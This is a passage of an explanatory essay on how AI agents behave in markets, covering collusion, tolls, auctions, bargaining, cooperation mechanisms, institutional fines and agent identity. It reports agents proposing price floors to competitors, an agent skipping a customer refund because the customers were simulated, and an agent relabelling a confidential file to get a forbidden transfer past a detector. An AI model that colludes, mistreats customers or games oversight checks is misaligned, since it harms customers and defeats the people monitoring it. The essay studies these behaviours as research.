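High prices don't always mean collusion. *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) argues that learning algorithms can end up with seemingly collusive prices because they explore too little. An algorithm that earns well at a high price may stop experimenting before it learns that undercutting pays. No seller is punishing another for undercutting, and the high price would disappear if one seller tried a lower one for long enough.

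Pricing algorithms may keep prices high because each expects punishment for cutting them, or because they explored too little and settled on high prices by mistake. Customers pay the same either way, but more exploration should correct the mistake, while it would make little difference if the sellers expect punishment. A test used by Calvano and colleagues can distinguish the two by forcing one seller to cut its price and checking whether the others retaliate and then return to the old price. The other sellers did so in their study, which is evidence against poor exploration as the explanation in that case, though not in every study of learning algorithms.

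Language models can also set high prices through bad judgement. In the Arena, Opus 4.8 priced a Coke well above its competitors and refused to lower the price even after sales stopped, justifying this as "premium positioning". It was not colluding, and the high price was not profitable. Poor exploration can't explain the explicit agreements, however, because an agent that proposes a price floor to its competitors is doing more than failing to try a lower price. The doubt about whether high prices show collusion applies mainly to sellers that matched prices without talking, such as those in the second version of Anthropic's game.

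The objection about the prompt applies more strongly to the Arena. Few employers threaten to shut down every agent except the most profitable, and an agent under that threat may behave differently from one with an ordinary job. Fable 5 also identified its setting as a simulation and sometimes used this as an excuse, for instance by noting that it could skip a customer's refund because the customers weren't real. It might behave better with real customers.

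But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.8 faced Fable 5 in the same Arena and started no cartels in the first five runs. Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even under pressure and in a simulation, which shows that it didn't treat every rule as suspended. Anthropic's pricing game produced price floors when each agent's only aim was to maximise its own profit. Many companies would give a pricing agent roughly the same aim, and they might not know that it was also writing to their competitors.

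## Can prices and auctions bring private and collective interests together?

An agent that has to pay for the harm it does to others has a reason to avoid that harm, even if it cares only about its own user. Such charges, called Pigouvian after Arthur Pigou, change which actions are best for the user without changing the agent's loyalty.

### A toll on the narrow road

In Pigou's example, everyone takes the narrow road and spends an hour travelling, although an even split would cut the average to 45 minutes. At the even split, one more car on the narrow road would delay the others by half an hour in total. Suppose the road's owner therefore charges a toll that drivers mind as much as half an hour of travel. Counting the toll as travel time, the narrow road now takes x + 0.5 hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it, and the wide road still takes 1 hour. The two are equal when x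 = 0.5, so the even split becomes an equilibrium.

The drivers are no better off yet. Those on the wide road still spend an hour, and those on the narrow road spend half an hour plus a toll worth another half hour. The whole gain is the toll revenue, worth a quarter of an hour per driver, and drivers benefit only if the owner refunds it. In Braess's network, drivers benefit without a refund. A toll of 0.5 on the shortcut leads them all to avoid it, so nobody pays and every trip takes 1.5 units of time instead of 2.

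An agent that pays for exactly the harm it causes will act as if it were minimising everyone's total cost, because its own cost plus the charge rises and falls with the total. It can therefore get stuck in the same bad equilibria as an altruist. In the earlier example of three agents with servers and links, selfish agents could leave the bad equilibrium, but agents that minimised the total could not. Selfish agents that paid for the delays they caused would also get stuck there. The charge makes the best outcome an equilibrium but doesn't ensure that the agents reach it.

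The owner also has to know how much delay each car causes. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) asked whether AI could help work out the best congestion prices for self-driving cars. The owner can at least measure traffic, but when agents compete for a computing slot, the harm to the losers depends on how much they wanted the slot, which only they know.

### Paying what the others lose

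The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, gets agents to reveal this. Suppose three agents bid 10, 8 and 3 for one computing slot. The highest bidder wins and pays 8, because without it the slot would have gone to the second agent, which values it at 8. The other two pay nothing. In general, each agent pays

(the most value the others could have had without it) − (the value the others get with it).

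With two identical slots and a limit of one per agent, the agents that bid 10 and 8 would both win. Each would keep out the agent that bid 3, so each would pay 3.

When the winner of an auction pays the second-highest bid, honest bidding is the best strategy because a winner's own bid doesn't affect the price it pays. Suppose a single slot is worth 10 to one agent and 8 to another. If the second agent bid 11 while the first bid honestly, it would win but pay 10, more than the slot is worth to it. If the first agent bid 7 while the second bid honestly, it would lose a slot it could have had for 8.

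Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested whether language models bid honestly in such an auction. In 30 trials with each of two models, the item always went to the agent that valued it most. One model bid its exact value every time, while the other bid its exact value only once but was usually close. Such small errors could still send the item to the wrong agent when values are nearly equal.

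An ascending clock auction needs less reasoning because an agent only has to keep checking whether the rising price is still below its value. The auction ends when only one bidder is left, which would happen at 8 in the example. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tests language models in both formats.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) objects that VCG assumes each agent has one stable set of preferences, whereas a language model's preferences depend on its prompt. The paper argues that under some prompts an agent would do better to misreport its preferences. The objection is weaker if the principal's preferences are the ones that count. Honest bidding is still best for a principal with a fixed valuation, though the agent may not report that valuation accurately.

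Many auctions use a simpler rule under which winners pay their own bids. Agents then bid less than their true value, and the agent that values the item most may lose. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) calculates how much welfare this could lose in a market where language models compete for prompts. Any equilibrium in that market keeps at least 79.9% of the best possible welfare, while the guarantee that holds for any market is about 63%. In 100,000 smaller markets drawn at random, the typical equilibrium usually kept more than 95%. These figures assume that the bidders reach an equilibrium.

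### Economies designed for agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose auctions for shared resources such as computing power, data and priority in a queue. Each user would start with the same amount of a separate currency. If two assistants wanted the same hotel room, one could let the other have it in return for payment, then spend that currency on something its user cared about more. Keeping the currency separate might also partly shield the ordinary economy from trouble among the agents.

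The idea of equal budgets comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed an "envy test" for fair division. A division passes if nobody would swap what they bought, plus their unspent money, for what someone else ended up with.

Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a field trial in which agents had no separate budgets. In June 2026, 239 personal agents worked for the residents of a month-long pop-up village in California. In serving their own users, the agents exhausted their shared credits. Separate budgets would at least have stopped one resident's agent from using up another's share.

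The economist Ronald Coase suggested instead that the people affected make a deal among themselves. If bargaining cost nothing, a factory and its neighbour would agree on any change that could benefit both, and no official would have to calculate a toll. Bargaining is usually too expensive when thousands of people are involved, but Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that AI agents could make it cheap. For example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma might charge diesel trucks a high price to enter the street. A delivery truck's agent would then pay the residents or choose another route, while an emergency vehicle would pass for free.

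*The Coasean Singularity?* also argues that agents could greatly reduce the cost of finding and making deals, and Obadia (2026) bases a programme at the British research agency ARIA on the same premise.

Krier's essay partly inspired the village trial, according to Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world*, and the trial gives some idea of how much easier bargaining might become. Agents held 11,593 negotiations over whether to introduce their users to each other. A typical negotiation that ended in agreement took 4.9 seconds, but it took about 20 hours from discovery until both people had accepted. The agents nearly eliminated the time spent haggling, but people still needed time to decide. The trial also covered only introductions, not deals over pollution or noise.

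### Planners that learn what to pay

A planner that doesn't know the right charge could learn it from how agents respond. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) had two simple learning programs play social dilemmas while a third program, the planner, gave them rewards and fines. Before adjusting a payment, the planner estimated how the change would affect what the players learned next.

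They tested the prisoner's dilemma and two other games. In Chicken, defecting is the better choice only if the other player cooperates. In the stag hunt, cooperating is the better choice if the other player cooperates too. The table shows how often both players cooperated after 4,000 rounds with the planner and after another 4,000 without it.

| Game | Never a planner | With the planner | After the planner stopped |
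|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted in the stag hunt because it is an equilibrium even without payments, so the planner only had to move the players there from another equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner had to stay, but maintaining cooperation became cheap. It first rewarded cooperation, then switched to threatening fines for defection, which it rarely had to collect once the players cooperated.

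The planner did best when it could calculate exactly how the players' choices affected their rewards. When it had to estimate this from play, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61.3% and the average payment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31. In 2020, Stephan Zheng and colleagues trained a similar planner to set taxes in a simulated economy. Real planners would face much less predictable agents, and some might misbehave on purpose to earn a reward for stopping.

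### Do language models trade well enough?

Prices guide a market only if traders respond to them sensibly. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post offers, and they trade when their offers meet. Human traders in a 1962 experiment came close to the competitive price within a few rounds, although each knew only their own limit price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with language models acting as 11 buyers and 11 sellers.

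By the fifth and last round, markets of GPT-5.4 mini agents captured 91% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro agents and 67% for agents on the full GPT-5.4. Even the best group's prices were about three times as scattered as the human traders'. The GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers by one cent at a time without ever closing the deal. Each was trying to get a good price for itself, as its instructions required, and together they missed trades that would have benefited both sides. Struski and colleagues add that these results make it harder to treat high prices among language-model sellers as evidence of collusion.

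Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested a larger market in *Magentic Marketplace*. Each customer's agent looked for a restaurant or contractor that met all the customer's requirements, talked to the businesses' agents and paid. When the system gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse when they had to search on their own.

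Giving agents more choice made outcomes even worse for customers. In the restaurant market with 100 customers and 300 businesses, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. They also tended to accept the first proposal they received, so a restaurant in such a market gains more from answering quickly than from cutting its prices. The fastest business had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones.

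These models are now old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. *BazaarBench* (2026) is a longer test in which 100 agents trade second-hand goods for 30 simulated days. Researchers can switch 20 of the agents to another model partway through.

Welfare figures from any such simulation need careful interpretation. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) describes market safeguards that seemed to work well, but the result depended largely on the software around the models. In tests with scripted sellers, the safeguards raised welfare only if the sellers would otherwise have destroyed some of it. In other cases, the safeguards only redistributed money or reduced welfare.

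### Why cheap bargaining can still fail

Even agents that bargain perfectly will miss some good deals. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no rules can ensure that a buyer and a seller make every worthwhile trade if each knows only its own valuation, it is uncertain who values the item more, both can walk away and nobody subsidises them. The buyer gains by understating how much it values the item, and the seller gains by overstating it.

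Krier's truck example shows the size of the problem. Suppose using the street would save the truck's owner between $0 and $1, and the fumes would cost the one household on it between $0 and $1, with every amount equally likely. Under VCG, both sides would report their amounts honestly, but the owner would pay the household's cost and the household would receive the owner's saving. If the cost were 50 cents and the saving 80 cents, someone else would have to supply the other 30 cents. Without a subsidy, the best possible rules let the truck through only when the saving exceeds the cost by at least 25 cents. They capture 84% of the possible gains but allow only 56% of the worthwhile trips.

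Faster agents can't remove this loss, because it comes from what each side hides, not from slow negotiation. Competition reduces it when many buyers and sellers trade the same thing. But when a truck needs every household's consent, the households don't compete with each other, and each has a reason to hold out for more.

Krier's answer to holdouts is a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately states the least they would accept from a developer, and the club makes one offer for the whole group. Krier argues that honesty is the best strategy, since an inflated claim could prevent the deal and wouldn't increase the claimant's own payment. The second reason depends on how the club sets the price. Suppose ten homeowners would each accept $10,000, the developer would pay up to $150,000, and the club asks for the sum of the claims and splits it equally. One owner who claims $30,000 raises the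 total from $100,000 to $120,000 and gets $12,000 instead of $10,000. Krier also suggests taxing people on the price they claim, which would discourage bluffing but would also tax people whose high claims are honest.

### Bidders who cooperate

VCG makes honesty the best strategy for an agent acting alone, but groups can do better by lying. In the auction with bids of 10, 8 and 3, the first agent could pay the second to bid 3. The price would fall from 8 to 3, leaving the two agents 5 to share. The second agent has no reason to break the agreement, because it would have to pay 10 to win a slot worth 8. The payment rule that encourages honest bidding therefore makes this collusion more stable than a price cartel, whose members can gain by undercutting each other.

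The slot still goes to the right agent in that case, and only the seller loses. With several slots, collusion can also give them to agents that value them less. Suppose one agent needs two slots and values the pair at 10, while two others want one slot each and value it at 3. If all bid honestly, the first agent gets both and pays 6. If the two small bidders each claim 10, they win and pay nothing, because by the stated bids the others' total value would be no higher if either one were absent. The slots then produce a value of 6 instead of 10.

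A single owner could do the same with two fake agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person, which would stop the fakes but not an agreement between two real owners. Language-model sellers in the simulated auction described earlier made such agreements as soon as they could chat.

### Unequal buyers and harms without a price

An auction measures what people will pay, which depends partly on what they have. If a slot is convenient for a rich user who bids 10 and vital for a poor user who can bid only 8, the rich user wins and the outcome counts as efficient. Bargaining has a similar problem. Krier points out that a poor farmer who needs cash may sell a factory the right to pollute, and that it matters whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Krier would leave that choice to democratic politics and give poorer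 people vouchers for agents.

Equal budgets correct for unequal wealth but not for differences in the agents' ability, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude agents trade their belongings for them. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran versions in which some people had the strong model Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of $12. People rated deals by the two models as equally fair, so those with the weaker agent apparently didn't notice their disadvantage. The participants were colleagues in a friendly market, and strangers might exploit a weak agent more.

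Some harms are too uncertain or disputed to price. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, note that Pigou's approach requires precise knowledge of the harm and Coase's requires bargaining without friction. They propose payments based on how far each party's action differs from the market average and on a public measure of the overall outcome. Nobody would have to reveal private information, but everyone must be able to observe the outcome. It is hard to see what the measure would be when one agent's bad example leads others to cheat.

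Krier accepts that prices are the wrong way to prevent catastrophic harm, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen, and that the state has to forbid it. No owner could pay for the damage afterwards, so liability would deter too little.

### A toll that destabilises traffic

Charging correctly for harm can also make a population less stable. A new calculation, not taken from Chotibut and colleagues, shows this in the two-road learning model. The model's only equilibrium is already the best split of traffic, so a toll cannot improve it, but a city that charged for congestion on all its roads would still charge there.

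Suppose each driver pays for the delay they cause others that day. When travel time rises in proportion to traffic, this delay equals the road's travel time. If the agents treat a minute's worth of toll like a minute of travel, they respond to costs of 2αNx on the wide road and 2βN(1 − x) on the narrow one. Doubling both costs leaves the equilibrium at b = β/(α + β), but it doubles the strength of the agents' reaction, a, from εN(α + β) to

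2εN(α + β).

In the earlier example, the traffic could settle with up to 9,500 cars (N = 95). The toll roughly halves that limit, to 4,700 cars (N = 47).

With 6,000 cars, for instance, traffic without a toll would settle at the best split, with an average trip of 12.6 minutes. With the toll, the agents react as strongly as 12,000 cars would without one, so the split keeps swinging and the average trip takes about 16 minutes. Agents that cared about other drivers' delays as much as their own would react just as strongly without a toll.

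A fixed toll doesn't have this effect. At the best split, a driver causes the same delay on either road, so a fixed toll equal to that delay is the same on both. It cancels out when the agents compare the roads, and the limit stays at 95. The toll of 0.5 in Pigou's example was also fixed. But a fixed toll becomes wrong when demand changes.

A toll that adjusts slowly is a compromise. If each day it moves a fraction w of the way from its old level to that day's harm, the traffic settles as long as

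εN(α + β) × b(1 − b) < 2 − w.

A toll that moves a tenth of the way each day lowers the limit only from 95 to 90. But if a road closed and congestion jumped to a new level, the toll would take 22 days to make nine-tenths of the adjustment.

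## Can contracts, reputation and sanctions make cooperation pay?

A toll works only if someone can and will charge it. The two agents that flood a server could also escape their dilemma without a toll, if something else made flooding worse for their companies than holding back. In that example, each company gets 3 if both agents hold back and 1 if both flood. If only one agent floods, its company gets 5 and the other gets 0.

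### Four ways to change the dilemma

The simplest change is to have the same agents meet again. Suppose another round follows with probability δ, and each agent holds back until the other floods, then floods forever. An agent that floods gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, so holding back is at least as good when δ is at least ½, by the same calculation as for the three vending machines. But a single accidental flood ends cooperation for good. A milder rule is to copy the other agent's last move. If two agents follow it, one accident makes them take turns flooding, and each then averages 2.5 per round instead of 3.

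Reputation extends the threat of retaliation to agents that change partners every round. Suppose a share q of partners look up an agent's record and flood against it if it has ever flooded. A habitual flooder gets 1 from those partners and 5 from the rest, so holding back earns at least as much as flooding only if q × δ is at least ½. With δ = 0.8, at least 62.5% of partners must check. The record also has to show whom an agent flooded against, because otherwise partners can't tell an agent that punished a flooder from a flooder.

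A mediator is a third party to which agents can delegate their move. Its plan is public. If both agents delegate, it holds back for both, and if only one does, it floods for that agent. The table shows A's payoff.

| | B delegates | B holds back | B floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **A holds back** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **A floods** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if B delegates. This works even if the agents meet only once.

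A contract attaches payments to actions. Suppose both companies agree that whoever floods pays the other 2.5. A company that floods alone then gets 2.5 instead of 5, and the company it harms gets 2.5 instead of 0. Holding back is now each agent's best choice whatever the other does, and if both hold back, nobody has to pay. Any payment above 2 has this effect.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that if everyone prefers some outcome to an existing equilibrium, each of these four mechanisms can make that outcome an equilibrium too, though repetition and reputation do so only when future rounds are likely enough. But the bad equilibrium remains, because if two agents each expect the other to reject the contract and flood, neither has a reason to do otherwise.

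### Which of them work for language models?

*CoopEval* compares the four mechanisms in practice. Tewolde and colleagues used four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Its payoffs are 2 each for cooperation, 1 each for defection, and 3 and 0 if only one defects.
- **Public goods game.** Three players contribute to a pot that grows by half before they share it.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the lower one wins a bonus at the other's expense, so each wants to undercut the other by one step.
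- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, in every combination. In the repeated games, the agents saw the last three rounds, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. To choose a mediator or contract, each agent proposed one, the group voted, and each agent then decided whether to use the winner.

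The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are converted from the published averages.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 58.7 |
| Reputation: partner's own record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32.1 |
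| Reputation: also the records of past partners | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 22.7 |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 69.5 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80.1 |

Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. The agents punished bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. But they hardly rewarded good ones, and cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Longer records reduced cooperation, although in theory they should increase it. Cooperation under reputation also tended to rise when further rounds were less likely, which is the opposite of what the incentives imply. Tewolde suggests that the agents struggled to interpret the histories and had no shared norm for judging them. Presenting reputations differently might therefore work better, and Tewolde warns against using the ranking to judge whole families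 of mechanisms.

Contracts did worst in a fifth game, the stag hunt, where cooperation needs only confidence that the other agent will cooperate too. Agents with contracts averaged 4.33 points out of 5, compared with 4.96 for agents that saw their partner's own record. The contracts seem to have confused the two weakest models.

A contract can also raise the total score while leaving one party worse off. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had free-ridden. The Qwen model averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player earns under full cooperation. These figures varied a lot between repetitions, but they are a reason to look at each party's score as well as the average.

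Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which the models that earned more gradually replaced the others. The average score rose to at least 99 with repetition, mediators or contracts, and fell to 2 with no mechanism. The high scores are encouraging because competition between agents usually favours defection. But the simulation only changed the proportions of the same six models, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained new ones to exploit the rules.

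The contracts in *CoopEval* were enforced automatically and immediately, but many real deals require one side to act first and trust the other to pay later. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested such deals in a board game. Two agents cross a grid of mostly red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step. One agent starts with no blue chips and the other with no red ones. An agent can promise to pay for its partner's later steps, then break the promise.

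With a contract, the agents first negotiate who will supply the chips for which squares. In one version, another model turns the deal into code that moves the chips automatically. In a second, the model rereads the negotiation at every turn and decides whether the deal covers the move. A third lets an agent promise part of its final score to a partner that helps it, which matters when only one of them needs help. The agents had done poorly on such unequal boards, and Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could produce better results than ordinary trading. No contract can cover every situation, but a grid of sixteen squares hardly tests this limit.

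### An institution that fines firms

All these tools work just as well for cartels, where the payment of 2.5 would punish a seller for undercutting. Someone outside a group may therefore want to make its cooperation unprofitable.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built a simulated institution for this purpose. Two firms make the same two products, and each can make a different one more cheaply. In every round, the firms choose how much of each product to make, and prices fall as total output rises. This is the market in which Lin and colleagues had found that language models specialise.

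The institution's rules form a "governance graph", a public list of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm in good standing can receive a warning, then fines, then a suspension during which it produces nothing. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 100%, with a minimum of $200. Warnings and suspensions expire, and a firm that behaves well for two rounds earns a credit that reduces its fines.

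One program, the Oracle, looks for signs of collusion in the published quantities and market shares. Another, the Controller, applies the penalties and can make only the moves that the graph lists. Neither changes a firm's decisions. The institution relies on deterrence, which works if

p × S ≥ the extra profit from colluding,

where p is the chance that collusion leads to a sanction and S is the expected loss from that sanction. If colluding brings in $100 more and one case in five leads to a sanction, the sanction must cost at least $500.

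Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this institution with an ungoverned market and with a written prohibition in each firm's prompt. They ran each version 90 times with matched and mixed pairs of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and graded collusion from tier 0 (no evidence) to tier 4 (severe).

| | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
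| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The graph lowered the mean tier for all six pairings. The prohibition had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored worse with it than without it. The threat of penalties was rarely enough by itself, since the institution had to act in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

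### What counts as collusion?

The tiers measure how far each firm specialises in one product and how far one firm dominates each product, relative to a competitive benchmark. The Oracle looks for the same two things, and the notices sent to firms instruct them to "diversify across commodities". The result therefore shows that firms divide the market less when an institution fines them for it and tells them how to stop. It is weaker evidence that customers gained, because the tiers don't measure prices or harm to customers.

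Firms can specialise enough to count as severely collusive without raising prices or profits, as a calculation from the figures for the market in Lin and colleagues' study shows. At the competitive benchmark, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and the price is about $63. The firms in the study often settled at roughly 80 and 5 units, which lowers the price to $57.50 and leaves each firm earning slightly less than at the benchmark.

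The tiers can also miss a real cartel. If each firm makes 30 units of each product, the price rises to $70 and both firms earn more than under competition. But neither firm specialises or dominates, so the outcome falls in tier 0. The Oracle has a separate check for firms whose quantities stay too similar, though they might avoid it by taking turns to produce a little more. Nobody has shown that the agents would find this strategy, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds.

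An institution could watch prices instead. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a simulated regulator whose penalties depend on the expected damage to customers and shrink as prices return to the competitive level. A real regulator would have to estimate that level without knowing the firms' costs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that reading sellers' messages can't reveal tacit collusion, which involves no messages. It recommends that marketplaces monitor agents' written reasoning as well as price patterns, and automatically suspend agents whose prices rise together. It also recommends making these controls compulsory, since the agents' owners profit from collusion too.

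The comparison with the written prohibition also has a weakness. The prohibition banned market division but also told each firm to maximise its own profit, and firms under it got no feedback. Firms under the graph got fines and, in every round, a notice of their status with advice on how to improve it. A version with the notices but no fines would show how much of the effect came from enforcement.

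Written rules can work when they are precise. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, gave an agent a confidential file and a choice between an in-house specialist and a better-paying outside one. Sending the file outside required approval. The agent broke this rule in 46 of 384 episodes when its instructions didn't mention it, in 27 when they stated it briefly, and in none when they stated it in detail. Software that blocked forbidden transfers did as well as the detailed rule if it tracked the file's original restrictions, though it had to step in during 51 episodes.

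A simpler version of that software relied on the file's current label and let 22 violations through, 18 of them by one model, DeepSeek V3.2. In one case, the agent relabelled the file, which made the transfer look permitted, and then sent it. Nobody had told the agents to look for a loophole. So agents can adapt to a detector's blind spots even without training against it.

### Names, deposits and liability

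Reputation and fines both depend on knowing who did what. Suppose an agent floods the server every round, each time under a new name that other agents trust. It earns 5 minus the cost of the name each round, while an honest agent earns 3, so reputation deters flooding only if a new name costs more than 2. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) makes the same point about agent markets in general, and lists exclusion, legal liability and the cost of re-entry as ways to make agents bear the consequences of their misconduct.

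Registering an identity for an AI agent is currently very cheap. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on public blockchains, has run on Ethereum since January 2026. It has separate registries for identities, feedback and independent checks of agents' work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most of the registered identities were placeholders with no working agent behind them. A single feedback record was enough to fake a reputation, and it cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on two other blockchains. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that removing suspect reviewers would leave between 15.8% and 86.8% of rated agents with no feedback, depending on the blockchain.

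In a Sybil attack, one party creates many fake identities. One defence is to group reviewers that share a source of funds and limit how much each group's reviews count. Proving that each agent belongs to a different owner is harder. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), methods that verify unique humans, such as biometrics, don't carry over to agents, because anyone can copy an agent for almost nothing. No current standard guarantees that two agents are separate.

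A deposit avoids some of this difficulty, because an agent with no history can still have something to lose. If an agent that floods loses its deposit with probability p, the deposit must be larger than 2/p to deter flooding. If only one flood in four is detected, the deposit must exceed 8, which is a lot to tie up for a deal worth 3. Large deposits would also keep out poorer owners, and someone still has to decide when an agent forfeits its deposit. Software on a blockchain can already hold money and release it under fixed conditions, but *Toward Web 4.0* treats deposits only as a possible basis for agent identity, not as an established system.

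Liability makes the principal pay after the harm, so it ties up no money beforehand. A fine doesn't change an agent's behaviour unless it affects the agent's objective or reaches its owner. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) translates human penalties into lower scores for agents that learn from rewards, and into restricted tools or exclusion for language models. These measures can stop a particular agent, but its owner can start another. Törnberg therefore argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) that identifiable people or organisations must be held accountable, supported by records of what their agents did and which models they used.

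Courts can already hold a company responsible for harm done through its software, and some insurers cover losses caused by AI. But agents can't yet be dependably linked to their principals. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) concludes that there is still no systematic way to tie together a responsible user, an agent's code and a point of accountability. Insurance would compensate victims when an owner can't afford to, but it would weaken deterrence unless careless owners paid higher premiums.

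### Is safety a problem of institutional design?

Some researchers think work of this kind should be central to AI safety. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), the theoretical companion to the experiment with fines, argues that training can't guarantee good behaviour once agents act in the world and interact with each other. It calls for environments in which following the rules is each agent's best response. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (Huang, Truong and colleagues) makes a similar argument about agents that share finite resources.

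Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, propose intervening earlier, when owners choose which agents to deploy. Using data on bargaining between 13 models, they calculated that limiting both sides to Google's Gemini models would raise total welfare at equilibrium by about 11%. They had to exclude one older Gemini model because including it created a second equilibrium that was worse than having no limit. Vouchers for owners who followed a recommendation would raise welfare by about 30%, at a cost of about 10% of the original welfare. Such payments suit platforms that already charge for their services, but open networks often have nobody to make or enforce them.

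Madmon and Tennenholtz also discuss the case against intervening. Markets may correct themselves, and a badly designed rule can stifle useful variety or prompt new kinds of gaming. Some owners will lose even if total welfare rises. In response, they propose developing ways to tell when intervention is worthwhile.

Another objection is that Pierucci and colleagues themselves expect capable agents to treat written rules as non-binding and to deceive their overseers. Such agents could also deceive a detector, and a fine deters only agents that expect to get caught. The case for institutions is strongest for agents that pursue profit openly, like the firms in the experiment, because institutions offer less protection against agents that hide what they are doing.

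Törnberg supports the institutional approach but warns that those who judge and punish agents can be biased or come under the control of the parties they oversee, and so wants their decisions to be public and open to appeal. Törnberg also doubts that rules designed for people will transfer directly to agents, because people have lasting identities, while agents can be copied, replaced or reconfigured. To test this, Törnberg proposes running matched populations of agents under different rules and comparing the results, as *CoopEval* does on a small scale.

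## Can limits on speed and volume keep fast agents stable?

Fines and contracts change what agents gain from their actions. They can't help the drivers in the two-road model, who already had the right incentives but overreacted to the latest travel times. A more direct remedy is to limit how fast agents act or how much they do at once. Stock exchanges and internet engineers adopted such limits after automated systems failed.

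### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The trouble began in the market for E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official account by staff of two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. In New York time, the sequence was:

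- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company starts selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. A program does the selling and aims for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
- **2:45 p.m.** The program has sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price is falling fast.
- **2:45:28 p.m.** Buyers' remaining orders cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software stops trading for five seconds.
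- **2:45:33 p.m.** Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to rise.
- **3:00 p.m.** In the past twenty minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 individual shares and funds have gone through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.
- **3:08 p.m.** The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price.

The selling program's rule allowed a feedback loop. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 60,000 a minute, it would try to sell 5,400, even though no new buyers had arrived. Something like this seems to have happened. According to the official report, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before the pause but added only about 200 to their holdings.

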